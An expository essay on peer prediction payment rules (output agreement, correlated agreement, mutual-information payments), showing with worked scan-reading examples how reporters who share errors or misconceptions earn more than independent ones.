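# How payment for agreement rewards shared errors when reporters' noise is correlated

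## How reports are paid for when nobody can check them

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people, or AI models, for answers that the payer cannot check. The payer asks several reporters the same question and sets each one's payment by comparing their answers. Economists and computer scientists developed these methods for tasks such as getting honest reviews from an online shop's customers, getting students in a large online course to grade one another's essays with some care, and buying image labels by the thousand. All of the methods rest on the observation that two people who look honestly at the same thing agree more often than two people who guess. But two people also agree when they make the same mistake, and a payer who sees only the answers has no direct way to tell whether the answer they agree on is correct. How much harm this does depends on which features of the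 answers the payer rewards.

*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) describes a medical company that buys labels, benign or malignant, for a batch of difficult scans from several hospitals. Nobody knows the correct labels. Suppose one hospital reads every scan carefully and another labels them all "benign". The company cannot tell from a single list of labels whether the hospital that sent it read the scans carefully.

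If a biopsy followed every scan, the company could pay for correct labels. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005) gives reasons why a payer often has no such result to check reports against. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The outcome may be private, like the number of times a car has broken down. It may come too late to motivate anybody now. Or it may depend on the reports themselves. If a member of an admissions committee can veto an applicant, the outcome will always agree with her negative rating.

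The truth, Y, is the correct answer to a task, such as whether a growth is malignant, and the payer never sees it. A reporter's signal, X, is what she concludes from looking at the scan, and it can be wrong. Her report is the answer she submits. Her strategy is the rule she uses to choose a report based on her signal. For example, she might always report her signal, always report "no", or report her signal on most scans and toss a coin for the rest.

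Truthful reporting means reporting one's own signal, while accuracy is how often a signal or a report equals the truth. A reader who mistakes a malignant growth for a benign one and writes "benign" has reported truthfully but inaccurately. A reader who sees "malignant" but writes "benign" to save time has reported untruthfully, even if the report happens to be correct. Peer prediction aims at truthful reporting, so when it works, the payer gets every reporter's honest opinion, including any errors.

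The payer chooses only the payment rule, and the reporters choose their own strategies, so evaluating a rule requires predicting which strategies they will settle on. A set of strategies, one for each reporter, is an equilibrium if no reporter can raise her expected payment by changing only her own strategy. One rule can have several equilibria, and some of them may pay reporters more than honesty does.

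Reporters' signals are conditionally independent if, once the truth is known, one reporter's signal doesn't help predict another's. The reporters' errors are then unrelated, and any tendency for their signals to agree comes only from the truth.

A small example will serve for all the rules. Two reporters answer yes/no tasks, and the truth is "yes" on half of them. Each reporter's signal is accurate 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the signals agree on 68% of tasks. The chances of each pair of signals are:

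| | Peer sees yes | Peer sees no |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter sees yes | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Reporter sees no | 0.16 | 0.34 |

### Output agreement

The simplest rule, called output agreement, is to give two reporters the same task and pay each 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't. The ESP game, an early image-labeling game, worked this way.

In the example, truthful reporters earn 0.68 per task on average. Truthful reporting is also an equilibrium here, because a reporter who sees "yes" knows that an honest peer says "yes" with probability 0.34/0.50 = 0.68, so she does better by reporting "yes". But this depends on "yes" and "no" being equally likely. Miller and his co-authors give the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low type, where a buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with the high type and 45% with the low type. Good experiences are then common overall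 (65%), and a buyer who has just had a bad one still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she is paid for matching, she reports a good experience, and the payer loses the minority opinions, which were probably the ones worth paying for.

Output agreement has a second fault, which remains even when yes and no are equally likely. If both reporters say "yes" to every scan, they always match and each earns 1.00, compared with 0.68 if both report honestly what they see. Neither reporter gains by being the only one to change, so this is also an equilibrium, and neither has to look at a scan.

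### Scoring a prediction of the peer's report

Miller and colleagues solved the minority problem by having the payer score a prediction of the peer's answer. The reporter still gives only her signal. The payer, who must know how likely each pair of signals is, uses her signal to calculate the probability of each answer the peer might give. He then scores these probabilities against the peer's actual answer.

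The scoring rule must be strictly proper. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. It is strictly proper if a person's expected score is highest only when she states exactly the probability she believes. A common choice is the logarithmic rule, whose score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened.

The buyer with the bad experience believes that the next buyer will have a good experience with probability 0.54 and a bad one with probability 0.46. If she reports honestly, the payer enters these numbers for her, and her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she claims a good experience, the payer enters 0.71 and 0.29, which don't match her beliefs, and her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. Honesty gives her the higher expected score, even though she thinks the next buyer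 will probably disagree with her. She doesn't need to calculate anything herself, as long as she trusts the payer to calculate correctly.

The payer can offset the negative scores by adding a constant to every payment. In an example from *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012), the lowest possible score is −1.43, so the payer adds 1.43 to every payment and no reporter owes money.

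Miller and his co-authors prove that truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium, so if the peer is honest, any other report earns less in expectation. The proof requires signals to be stochastically relevant, meaning that different signals lead to different predictions about the peer. The authors show that when signals are conditionally independent and different kinds of product produce different patterns of signals, this requirement fails only by coincidence.

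The method still has two weaknesses, because the payer and all the reporters must share the same beliefs about the product and the signals, and the payer must know these beliefs in advance. Miller and his co-authors suggest learning them from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes point out that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without being paid for it, there is no need to pay them for honesty now, and if they did not, the payer can't learn their beliefs from the old ratings.

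The other weakness, which also spoils output agreement, is that reporters can earn more by agreeing to give the same answer whatever they see. In the scan example, two honest reporters each expect 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.63 under the logarithmic rule. If both always say "yes", the payer predicts a "yes" from the peer with probability 0.68, and each earns ln 0.68 = −0.39. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two reporters and a single yes/no task, every rule that asks only for signals and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium, where the reports ignore the signals, that pays more.

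### Correlated agreement

The way out is to use more than one task. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, were concerned with crowd workers, who form an opinion about a task only because it is their job, and who therefore need a reason to make the effort as well as a reason to be honest. Their rule for yes/no tasks goes like this:

1. Give each reporter at least two tasks, with at least one task in common and at least three tasks in all.
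2. Pick a shared task as the bonus task. From the remaining tasks, pick one that the reporter answered and a different one that the peer answered, as penalty tasks. Neither reporter knows which tasks these will be.
3. Pay 1 if the two reports on the bonus task match. Subtract 1 if the reporter's answer on her penalty task matches the peer's answer on the other penalty task.

The subtracted term measures how often the two reporters would match by habit. Reporters who say "yes" to everything always match on both the bonus and penalty tasks, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Coin-tossers match half the time on both and earn 0 on average. Honest reporters in the example match on 68% of bonus tasks. Their signals on two different tasks are independent and match 50% of the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. This 0.18 is the baseline for the discussion of correlated errors that follows.

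When both reporters answer the same N tasks, the payer can skip the drawing of tasks and average over everything, as Kong and colleagues do:

payment = (share of the N tasks on which the reports match) − (share of the N(N − 1) pairs of different tasks on which they match).

For yes/no tasks it is possible to write down what every strategy earns. Suppose the reporter says "yes" with probability a when she sees "yes" and with probability b when she sees "no", and that c and d are the same two probabilities for her peer. Their expected payment is then 0.18 × (a − b) × (c − d). Truthful reporters have a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, which gives 0.18. A reporter who ignores her signal has a = b and earns nothing, whatever her peer does. Neither bracket can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so no pair of strategies earns more than 0.18. (Two brackets of −1 also multiply to 1, which is the case of two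 reporters who both swap "yes" and "no" throughout.)

Counting only exact matches can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose students grade essays from one to five. A student who thinks an essay deserves a one has reason to expect that her peer is more likely than usual to give it a one, and also more likely than usual to give it a two. Both students then earn more if they write "one" whenever they think one or two. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. The condition under which exact matching is safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

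Their remedy, which they named correlated agreement, is to change what counts as a match. For every pair of answers i and j, compute

Δ(i, j) = P(reporter sees i and peer sees j) − P(reporter sees i) × P(peer sees j).

A positive Δ means that two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. The payer counts a pair of reports as a match whenever its Δ is positive, so "one" and "two" count as agreeing. The payment is still matches on the bonus task minus matches on the penalty tasks. In the scan example, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for the two agreeing pairs and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 for the two disagreeing pairs, so only exact matches count and the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

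No pair of strategies has a higher expected payment than truthful reporting. Truthful reporters earn, on average, the sum of all the positive entries of Δ. Any other pair of fixed strategies earns the sum of some selection of entries, which cannot be larger. Strategies that involve coin tosses are averages of fixed ones, so they do no better. A reporter who gives the same answer whatever she sees earns zero on average, because her expected payment is a sum of whole columns of Δ and each column adds up to zero.

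A payer who does not know the signs of Δ can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues propose splitting the tasks into two halves and scoring each half with the signs estimated from the other, so that no answer affects the signs used to score it. This requires many tasks, and the number needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

### Payment by mutual information

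Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, put these rules under one idea: pay each reporter for how much her report reveals about her peer's report. The standard measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two signals it is

I(X1;X2) = sum over all pairs of P(x1, x2) × log₂ [ P(x1, x2) / (P(x1) P(x2)) ].

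The example gives 0.68 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 × log₂(0.16/0.25) = 0.096 bits. This is small, but the payer can multiply it by any sum of money, so all that matters is how it ranks against the values other strategies give.

What makes mutual information suitable for payments is information monotonicity: garbling a signal, independently of the peer's, can only lower the payment. Let R be the report that a reporter produces from her signal X1, possibly with some coin-tossing of her own. Now ask how much X1 and R together reveal about the peer's signal X2. One can count X1 first and then whatever R adds, and R adds nothing, because it consists of X1 and coins that have no connection to the peer. So the total is I(X1;X2). One can also count R first and then whatever X1 adds, which may be something and is never less than nothing. So the total is at least I(R;X2). Put together,

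I(R;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2).

The same argument works with the peer's report in place of the peer's signal, so it holds whether or not the peer is honest. Suppose one reporter in the example reads her scans honestly but changes a quarter of her "no" answers to "yes". Her mutual information with an honest peer drops from 0.096 to 0.057 bits, and her correlated agreement payment drops from 0.18 to 0.135.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove the inequality for a family of measures. One such measure replaces the logarithm with the sum of the absolute differences between P(x1, x2) and P(x1) P(x2). They show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is half of this sum whenever two honest reporters each have at least an even chance of being right. In the example, the four differences are 0.09 each, so the sum is 0.36 and the payment is 0.18. The method of Miller and his co-authors also fits this family. If the payer uses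 the logarithmic rule and subtracts the score that he would have given to a prediction made without any report, the average payment to honest reporters is the mutual information of their signals.

Mutual information is defined on probabilities, but the payer has only a finite set of reports. Estimating it from the frequencies in those reports goes wrong when there are few of them. If two reporters answer two tasks by tossing coins, there is a one-in-four chance that each answers "yes" once and "no" once. Their answers then look perfectly related, and the estimated mutual information is a full bit. On average the estimate is 0.25 bits, even though the answers are pure noise. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by letting the number of tasks go to infinity.

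Determinant mutual information, a later proposal of Kong's, needs only four tasks. For yes/no reports, it uses the determinant of the two-by-two table of joint probabilities, here 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, and the payer pays an estimate of its square. Garbling multiplies the determinant by a factor between −1 and 1, so it cannot raise the square. Four tasks are enough for an estimate that is right on average. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that this is the only measure of its kind, up to a scale factor, that a payer can estimate in this way from four or five yes/no tasks, and that with three or fewer the only such measure is zero. The ordinary mutual information above has no such estimate for any fixed number of tasks. One drawback is that with more than two possible answers the determinant is often zero even when the reports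 are related, because it is zero unless the table has full rank.

Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three tasks because they don't square the determinant. Their payment for yes/no reports is twice the determinant, 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. This payment is negative when reports disagree more often than they would by chance, so a payer who uses it has to assume that honest reporters tend to agree. Squaring the determinant takes a fourth task but removes the need for that assumption.

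### What the guarantees promise, and on what terms

All of these rules can make truthful reporting an equilibrium, although output agreement does so only when a reporter's own signal is also her best guess at her peer's signal. Output agreement and the original method can also have an equilibrium in which reporters do no work and are paid more.

Under correlated agreement, no pair of strategies pays more than truthful reporting, and any pair in which somebody ignores her signal pays strictly less. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness. They call a rule "strongly truthful" if truthful reporting pays strictly more than every other pair of strategies, except those in which both reporters relabel their answers in the same one-to-one way, such as swapping "yes" and "no". Correlated agreement is not always strongly truthful. If "monkey" and "ape" are correlated with exactly the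 same answers, a labeler who calls every ape a monkey loses nothing. In the data from online courses, about half of the questions had no such pair of grades.

Payment by mutual information gives the strongest guarantee in one respect, which is that a reporter does best by being truthful whatever strategies the others use, and nobody's payment goes up if she stops. Relabeling the signals pays as much as telling the truth here too, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule that starts without knowledge of the signals can remove this tie.

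These promises depend on several conditions. Reporters must care only about the payment, so a diner who wants to keep her favorite restaurant uncrowded falls outside the theory. For the rules that compare answers across tasks, the tasks must look alike before anyone examines them and come to each reporter in random order; otherwise the reporters could agree to say "yes" on odd-numbered scans and "no" on even-numbered ones. The reporters must also have nothing else to coordinate on, such as a cue that takes little effort to observe.

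Reporters must also find the effort worthwhile, which the payer can partly control by setting the value of a unit. Suppose reading a scan properly costs a reporter the equivalent of 9 cents. Under the averaged form of correlated agreement, an honest reader with an honest peer earns 0.18 units a scan, so a unit must be worth more than 50 cents for reading to pay better than guessing. If she thinks the peer reads only half of his scans and guesses the rest, her expected earnings halve and the unit must be worth more than a dollar. If she thinks he reads none, no price is high enough. Kong and Schoenebeck accept as unavoidable that a reporter works only if she expects enough of the others to work.

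Neither correlated agreement nor payment by mutual information requires reporters' errors to be independent. The proofs above hold for any joint distribution of signals, whatever made the signals alike. Independence mattered only for calculating the 0.18 that two reporters with 80% accuracy earn when the truth is all they have in common.

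## What an agreement payment measures

Correlated agreement and payment by mutual information both reward a reporter for what her reports have in common with her peer's. The payer hopes this is the truth, but the theorems about honest reporting don't guarantee it, because they also hold when both reporters studied the same misleading textbook.

### The case for reading the payment as a reward for truth

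The case rests on three assumptions about the reporters:

- Each reporter has one signal per task, and she works out her report from that signal, perhaps with the help of a coin.
- The signals are related only through the truth, which is the condition of conditional independence.
- The reporters toss their coins separately, so the way one of them garbles her signal has no connection with the way the other garbles his.

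If each reporter has a single signal and randomizes independently of the others, information monotonicity holds, and Kong and Schoenebeck need no other assumption to prove that honest reporting pays best. Their model consists of reporters and a joint distribution of signals, with no variable for a correct answer. The theorem therefore applies to two critics rating paintings, where there may be no correct answer, as well as to two radiologists.

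The theorem holds only if the readers flip separate coins. If both watch the same coin, flipped once per scan, and write "yes" whenever it comes up heads, they match on every scan and on half of the pairs of different scans. They then earn 0.50 under correlated agreement and 1 bit under mutual information, compared with 0.18 and 0.096 bits for honest reading. The theorem is also about average payments over many tasks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that a reporter who sees "yes" on every task in a short batch knows that honest reporting will earn her exactly zero when the payer estimates mutual information from the reports.

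Conditional independence does a different job, which is to connect the payment to the truth. If the truth is the only link between the signals, the peer's signal is itself a garbled copy of the truth, and the garbling has no connection with the reporter's signal. Monotonicity then applies a second time, with the truth in the place of the peer's signal:

I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;Y).

So a reporter can't earn more than her signal reveals about the truth. In the scan example, a payer without a signal has one bit of uncertainty about whether a growth is malignant, because the two answers are equally likely. A signal with 80% accuracy reduces this to 0.722 bits, so it reveals 0.278 bits about the truth. The reporter earns 0.096 bits.

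Better readers also earn more. A reader who is right with probability p matches an independent peer of 80% accuracy on a fraction 0.2 + 0.6p of the scans, so correlated agreement pays her 0.6p − 0.3 on average. That is 0.24 at 90% accuracy, 0.12 at 70%, and zero at 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. A payer could therefore use the payments to find his best readers without learning any correct answers.

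Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, prove a general version of this for yes/no questions. They assume that the questions are alike beforehand, that forecasters' signals are conditionally independent, and that everybody reports truthfully. With enough questions and forecasters, correlated agreement then ranks the forecasters by how strongly their reports are related to the truth. (A forecaster who is always wrong would rank as high as one who is always right, so the payer must also assume that forecasters do better than guessing.)

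Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on 14 sets of human forecasts, half of them from forecasting tournaments. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the 10% of participants with the best peer scores, or of the top ten if that was more people. These averages were consistently more accurate than the forecasts from four existing methods that also don't use correct answers. This is decent evidence that peer scores can pick out good forecasters. It doesn't show that the forecasters' errors were independent, and Wang and colleagues say it is often hard or impossible to know how far their assumptions hold in practice.

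### Splitting the payment in two

When errors are not independent, the payment depends on more than the truth. Calculating exactly how much more requires the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Y), which is how much can be learned about one signal from the other when the truth Y is already known, averaged over the possible values of Y. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the signals are conditionally independent given Y.

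Now ask how much the reporter's signal X1 reveals about two things taken together, the peer's signal and the truth. There are two ways to add it up. One can count what X1 reveals about the truth and then what it reveals about the peer's signal to somebody who knows the truth:

I(X1;Y) + I(X1;X2|Y).

Or one can count what X1 reveals about the peer's signal and then what it reveals about the truth to somebody who has the peer's signal:

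I(X1;X2) + I(X1;Y|X2).

Both sums give the same total. Setting them equal and moving one term across gives

I(X1;X2) = [ I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2) ] + I(X1;X2|Y).

The left side is the payment to an honest reporter whose peer is also honest. The bracket on the right measures the overlap in what the two reporters know about the truth. It equals the information her signal gives about the truth, minus the part that the peer's signal doesn't supply. The last term is the shared error, which is the similarity between the signals that the truth doesn't explain.

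With independent errors, the last term is zero, and the payment measures only the overlap in what the two reporters know about the truth. In the scan example, the bracket is 0.278 − 0.182 = 0.096. Each reader knows 0.278 bits about the truth, but 0.182 of them would be new to someone who has the other reader's signal, and the payer pays nothing for those. Even in this best case, the payment covers only the knowledge that a reporter's peer can confirm, so an expert among people who know nothing would earn nothing.

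The bracket can be negative, so it is not simply the "truth part" of the payment. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an extreme example. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and Y is whether the two coins landed differently. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. So I(X1;Y) is 0 and I(X1;Y|X2) is 1, which makes the bracket −1. The last term is +1, because anyone who knows Y and one coin can work out the other. The payment is the sum of the two, which is zero even though Alice and Bob together know Y.

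The last term measures every connection between the signals that remains once the truth is known. "Shared error" is a poor name for it when two people hold complementary pieces of a puzzle, since neither has made an error. The name fits the cases that matter most for this subject, in which several reporters judge the same thing and sometimes make the same mistake.

Frongillo and colleagues are interested in when agreement does guarantee accuracy. They study two honest people who exchange estimates until they nearly agree, and they ask when the estimate they end with must be a good one. Their answer is that it must be good if the signals are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to somebody who already has the other. (If one measures worth in bits, this is the requirement that the bracket not be negative, though they need it to hold within every subset of cases that the conversation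 might narrow things down to.)

This result does not show that people who agree are right, because it counts an estimate as accurate if it is close to what the two people would believe after pooling everything they know. Identical signals are the perfect example of substitutes. Two people with the same signal agree from the start, and pooling their knowledge would change nothing, so their estimates count as accurate even if the signal, and therefore both people, are wrong on one scan in five.

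### Two readers who share some of their mistakes

The scan example can show how the split changes as errors become more alike. Suppose that on each scan, with probability r, both readers receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise each receives her own independent signal, also right 80% of the time. Neither reader knows whether they share a signal. Each reader is 80% accurate whatever the value of r, so checking each one separately against biopsies would not reveal a change in r.

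When the draws are separate, the readers match on 68% of scans, and when they receive the same draw they always match. So they match on 0.68(1 − r) + r = 0.68 + 0.32r of the scans. On pairs of different scans they still match half the time, because draws for different scans have nothing to do with each other. Correlated agreement therefore pays

0.68 + 0.32r − 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32r.

Two readers of this accuracy earn 0.18 when their reports are related only through the truth, and this amount doesn't change with r. They earn the rest because they share draws.

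| r | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Payment | For accuracy | For shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

At r = 0.5 the readers make the same mistake on 12% of scans, three times as often as independent readers would, and they earn almost twice as much. At r = 1 their reports are always identical, and they earn nearly three times as much as independent readers.

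Mutual information changes in the same direction, but more steeply. The last column of the next table gives I(X1,X2;Y), the information the two signals together provide about the truth, which is what the payer gets for the money. All amounts are in bits.

| r | Payment I(X1;X2) | Overlap about the truth (the bracket) | Shared error I(X1;X2&#124;Y) | What the pair reveals about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
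| 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.343 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.278 |

As r rises from 0 to 1, the payment increases more than tenfold, while the payer's information about the truth falls by 40%. At r = 0 a second reader is useful because the two are right 94% of the time when they agree, and when they disagree the payer knows that the scan needs another look. At r = 1 the second reader's reports are identical to the first's.

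With independent errors, a reader can earn no more than the information her signal gives about the truth, which is 0.278 bits for these readers. The table also shows that correlated errors can raise payments above this limit. At r = 0.5, they already earn 0.366 bits.

Less obviously, the bracket grows with r too, although neither reader has become any better. This follows from what the bracket measures. The pair's joint information about the truth is the sum of what each reader knows, less the overlap:

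I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − bracket.

Each reader's own knowledge is fixed at 0.278 bits, so each extra bit of overlap between two readers reduces what the payer learns by one bit. At r = 0.5, the payer learns 0.278 + 0.278 − 0.213 = 0.343 bits. Even if the payer could remove the shared error term from the payment and pay for the bracket alone, the payment would still reward equally accurate readers for knowing the same things as each other.

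Errors can also overlap less than they would by chance. Suppose two readers of 80% accuracy never make a mistake on the same scan, perhaps because one is weak on small growths and the other on blurred films. Both are right on 60% of scans and exactly one is right on the other 40%, so whenever they agree, they are right. Together their reports give 0.60 bits about the truth, more than any pair in the table. But they match on only 60% of scans, so correlated agreement pays them 0.10, and mutual information pays them 0.029 bits, less than a third of what it pays independent readers. The bracket for this pair is −0.044. Both payments are the lowest for any pair considered here with 80% accuracy.

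The payments also no longer rank readers by accuracy. Two poor readers, each right on 60% of scans, agree on 76% of scans if they share a noise draw half the time. They earn 0.26 under correlated agreement, while two independent readers with 80% accuracy earn 0.18. If the payment is mutual information, the poor readers earn 0.205 bits and the good ones 0.096.

The payer cannot detect shared errors from the two lists of reports alone. Two readers with independent errors and an accuracy of p match on p² + (1 − p)² of scans. For p = 0.912 this is 84%, the same as for the 80%-accurate readers who share half their draws. Both pairs also say "yes" half the time, so they produce the same table of joint reports, and anything the payer calculates from that table will be the same for both. If he assumes independence, he will conclude that his 80%-accurate readers are right 91% of the time, or, at r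 = 1, that they are never wrong.

The same difficulty comes up in machine learning when people want to train a predictor without correct labels. In *Water from Two Rocks*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) consider using two sources to forecast which startups will succeed: facts about each company, and a survey of amateur investors. They show how to train one predictor on each source by maximizing the mutual information between the predictions. They also say that the problem has no solution without some assumption about how the sources relate to the truth. They assume that the sources are independent given the truth, which in their words then contains "all common information" between the two.

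The truth may not be the only thing that fits this description. They discuss the case in which one of the two sources is a column of noisy labels, each a possibly mistaken version of the right answer. A predictor that forecasts the right answer achieves the maximum, but so does one that forecasts the noisy label, because the two sources are also independent once one knows the noisy label. They conclude that the data cannot separate these solutions without some side information. Likewise, for the two readers at r = 1, the shared signal explains the agreement completely, and the payer cannot learn from the reports that the truth differs from that signal.

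### What output agreement elicits

Output agreement pays for matching answers and subtracts nothing. Waggoner and Chen (2014) show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that it elicits common knowledge, in a technical sense. It doesn't measure mutual information.

They describe the world by a list of possible states, only one of which is real. They represent what a person can find out by a partition, which divides the list into groups. She learns which group the real state is in but can't tell apart the states within that group. Suppose an image shows a wolf, a husky or a dachshund. Ann can tell dogs from wolves but knows nothing about breeds, so her partition is {wolf}, {husky, dachshund}. Ben can recognize all three animals, so his partition is {wolf}, {husky}, {dachshund}.

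The common-knowledge partition is the finest partition that doesn't split any group in anyone's partition. For Ann and Ben it is {wolf}, {husky, dachshund}, the same as Ann's. It leaves out Ben's knowledge of breeds because Ann doesn't have it.

Now suppose Carl takes Ben's place. Carl can recognize a dachshund but can't tell a husky from a wolf, so his partition is {wolf, husky}, {dachshund}. The common-knowledge partition must keep the husky with the dachshund, as Ann's does, and the husky with the wolf, as Carl's does, so it puts all three animals in a single group. When the image shows a dachshund, Ann and Carl both know that it is a dog, but this isn't common knowledge between them. Ann sees only that it is some kind of dog, so for all she knows it is a husky, in which case Carl would think it might be a wolf.

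Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both reporters give the right answer according to their common knowledge, provided that the payment falls whenever their answers move further apart. This holds for any question and any partitions the reporters have. In this equilibrium, Ann and Ben would both call a husky a "dog", even when asked to name the animal as exactly as they can. Ben would lose money by saying "husky", because Ann would never say it.

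"Right according to common knowledge" is a weak guarantee. If two readers are identical copies, their signal is common knowledge, and in equilibrium both report it, even the one time in five when it is wrong. If they share only half their draws, any combination of signals can occur, so neither reader's signal is common knowledge. The theorem then guarantees only the equilibrium in which both give one fixed answer for every scan, although honest reporting is also an equilibrium in the scan example.

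Reporters may not even reach the common-knowledge answer. Waggoner and Chen give a three-state example, translated here into animals. Wolves make up 40% of the images, huskies 35% and dachshunds 25%. Ann and Carl must each say "wolf" or "dog", and each earns 1 if their answers match.

Suppose Ann first expects Carl to say what he thinks most likely. Carl can't tell wolves from huskies, and there is a 53% chance that such an animal is a wolf, so he says "wolf" for both and "dog" only for dachshunds. When Ann sees a dog, she thinks there is a 58% chance that it is a husky and that Carl will say "wolf", so she says "wolf" too. She also says "wolf" when she sees a wolf. Carl can work out that Ann always says "wolf", so his best reply is to do the same. They end up calling every animal a wolf, even the dachshunds, which both of them know are dogs. The common-knowledge answer would have been "dog",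 since 60% of the images show one.

If the payer instead asks for a number, such as the probability that the animal is a dog, and subtracts the squared difference between the two answers from the payment, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads both reporters to the common-knowledge answer, here 0.60 for every image. Waggoner and Chen prove that this happens for any question about an average. It isn't guaranteed for questions about the most likely answer or the median.

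### What no rule can promise, and where independence matters

It would be natural to look for a rule that does better than common knowledge and gets everybody's full opinion out of them, whatever their partitions. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that there is none. More exactly, no rule guarantees an equilibrium in which every untruthful answer earns less than a truthful one if all of the following hold:

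- The payments depend on the reports alone, and the payer makes no use of any knowledge of what reporters can observe and how their signals are related.
- The rule has to work for every possible set of partitions and probabilities.
- The question is not trivial, so that for somebody the truthful answer depends on what she sees.

The requirement that untruthful answers earn strictly less is essential. A flat fee makes truthful reporting an equilibrium for all kinds of reporters, but only because every answer pays the same.

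In the proof, one expert is among reporters who can't tell the states apart and so answer the same way in every state. Her pay for any given answer is therefore also the same in every state, so an answer that is best for her in one state is best in all of them. In some state that answer is untruthful. In the 2014 paper, Waggoner and Chen extend the argument from full opinions to anything more detailed than common knowledge. Output agreement is thus the best a payer can do without assuming anything about the reporters.

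So a payer who wants more has to assume something, and many early methods assumed conditional independence, which is stronger than necessary. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, identify the weakest assumption that suffices when the payer asks for signals. It is a looser version of the stochastic relevance that Miller and his co-authors required. Different signals must lead to different predictions about the other reporters taken together, but not necessarily about each one separately. If this condition holds, a payer who knows all the probabilities can make honest reporting strictly best by scoring the prediction that each report implies about everyone else's reports. If it fails, no rule can do so, even with that knowledge.

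Correlated errors strengthen a reader's incentive to report what she saw. With independent errors, a reader who sees "yes" expects her peer to say "yes" with probability 0.68. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects to earn 0.27 more per scan by reporting honestly than by saying "no". If the readers share half their draws, the probability rises to 0.84 and the advantage of honesty to 1.13, about four times as large. The payer gets a stronger guarantee that each reader is reporting what she saw, but he can learn less about the scan from the two reports together.

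## Which shared errors are paid, and who loses by correcting them

The two readers who shared some of their draws made mistakes in both directions, calling a malignant growth benign as often as the reverse. Real mistakes often go mostly in one direction. A cautious reader calls too many growths malignant, and a bad textbook can teach a generation of readers to misjudge the same kind of shadow. Correlated agreement pays very different amounts in these cases, even when every reader is right 80% of the time.

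### Leans, slips and misconceptions

The simplest lean is to say "yes", meaning malignant, to every scan. As before, two readers who do this earn nothing. But *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) shows that ignoring the scans is still an equilibrium, because looking at a scan doesn't raise a reader's pay when the peer's answers don't depend on it.

A milder lean toward "yes" doesn't change the readers' pay. Suppose each reader recognizes every malignant growth but, out of caution, also calls a benign one malignant 40% of the time, and the two make these errors independently. Each is then right on 80% of scans and says "yes" to 70%. They match on 76% of scans, compared with 68% for equally accurate readers who err equally often in both directions. But saying "yes" this often also raises their rate of matching on different scans from 50% to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. They earn 0.76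 − 0.58 = 0.18, the same as the 0.68 − 0.50 earned by readers without the lean.

Finally, suppose the readers aren't cautious but have both studied a textbook that says every growth with a ragged edge is malignant. All malignant growths have ragged edges, and so do 40% of the benign ones. Each reader is again right on 80% of scans and says "yes" to 70% of them. This time, however, the mistakes fall on the same scans, so the two always match, and they earn

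1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42.

A payer who checked readers one at a time against biopsies couldn't tell a textbook reader from a cautious one, because both have the same accuracy and bias and make the same kind of mistake. Yet textbook readers earn more than twice as much.

| Pair of readers | Accuracy of each | Both wrong | Correlated agreement | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
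| Independent slips in both directions | 80% | 4% | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| Independent slips toward "yes" | 80% | 8% | 0.18 | 0.127 |
| Shared misconception toward "yes" | 80% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.881 |
| Shared mistakes in both directions | 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.000 |

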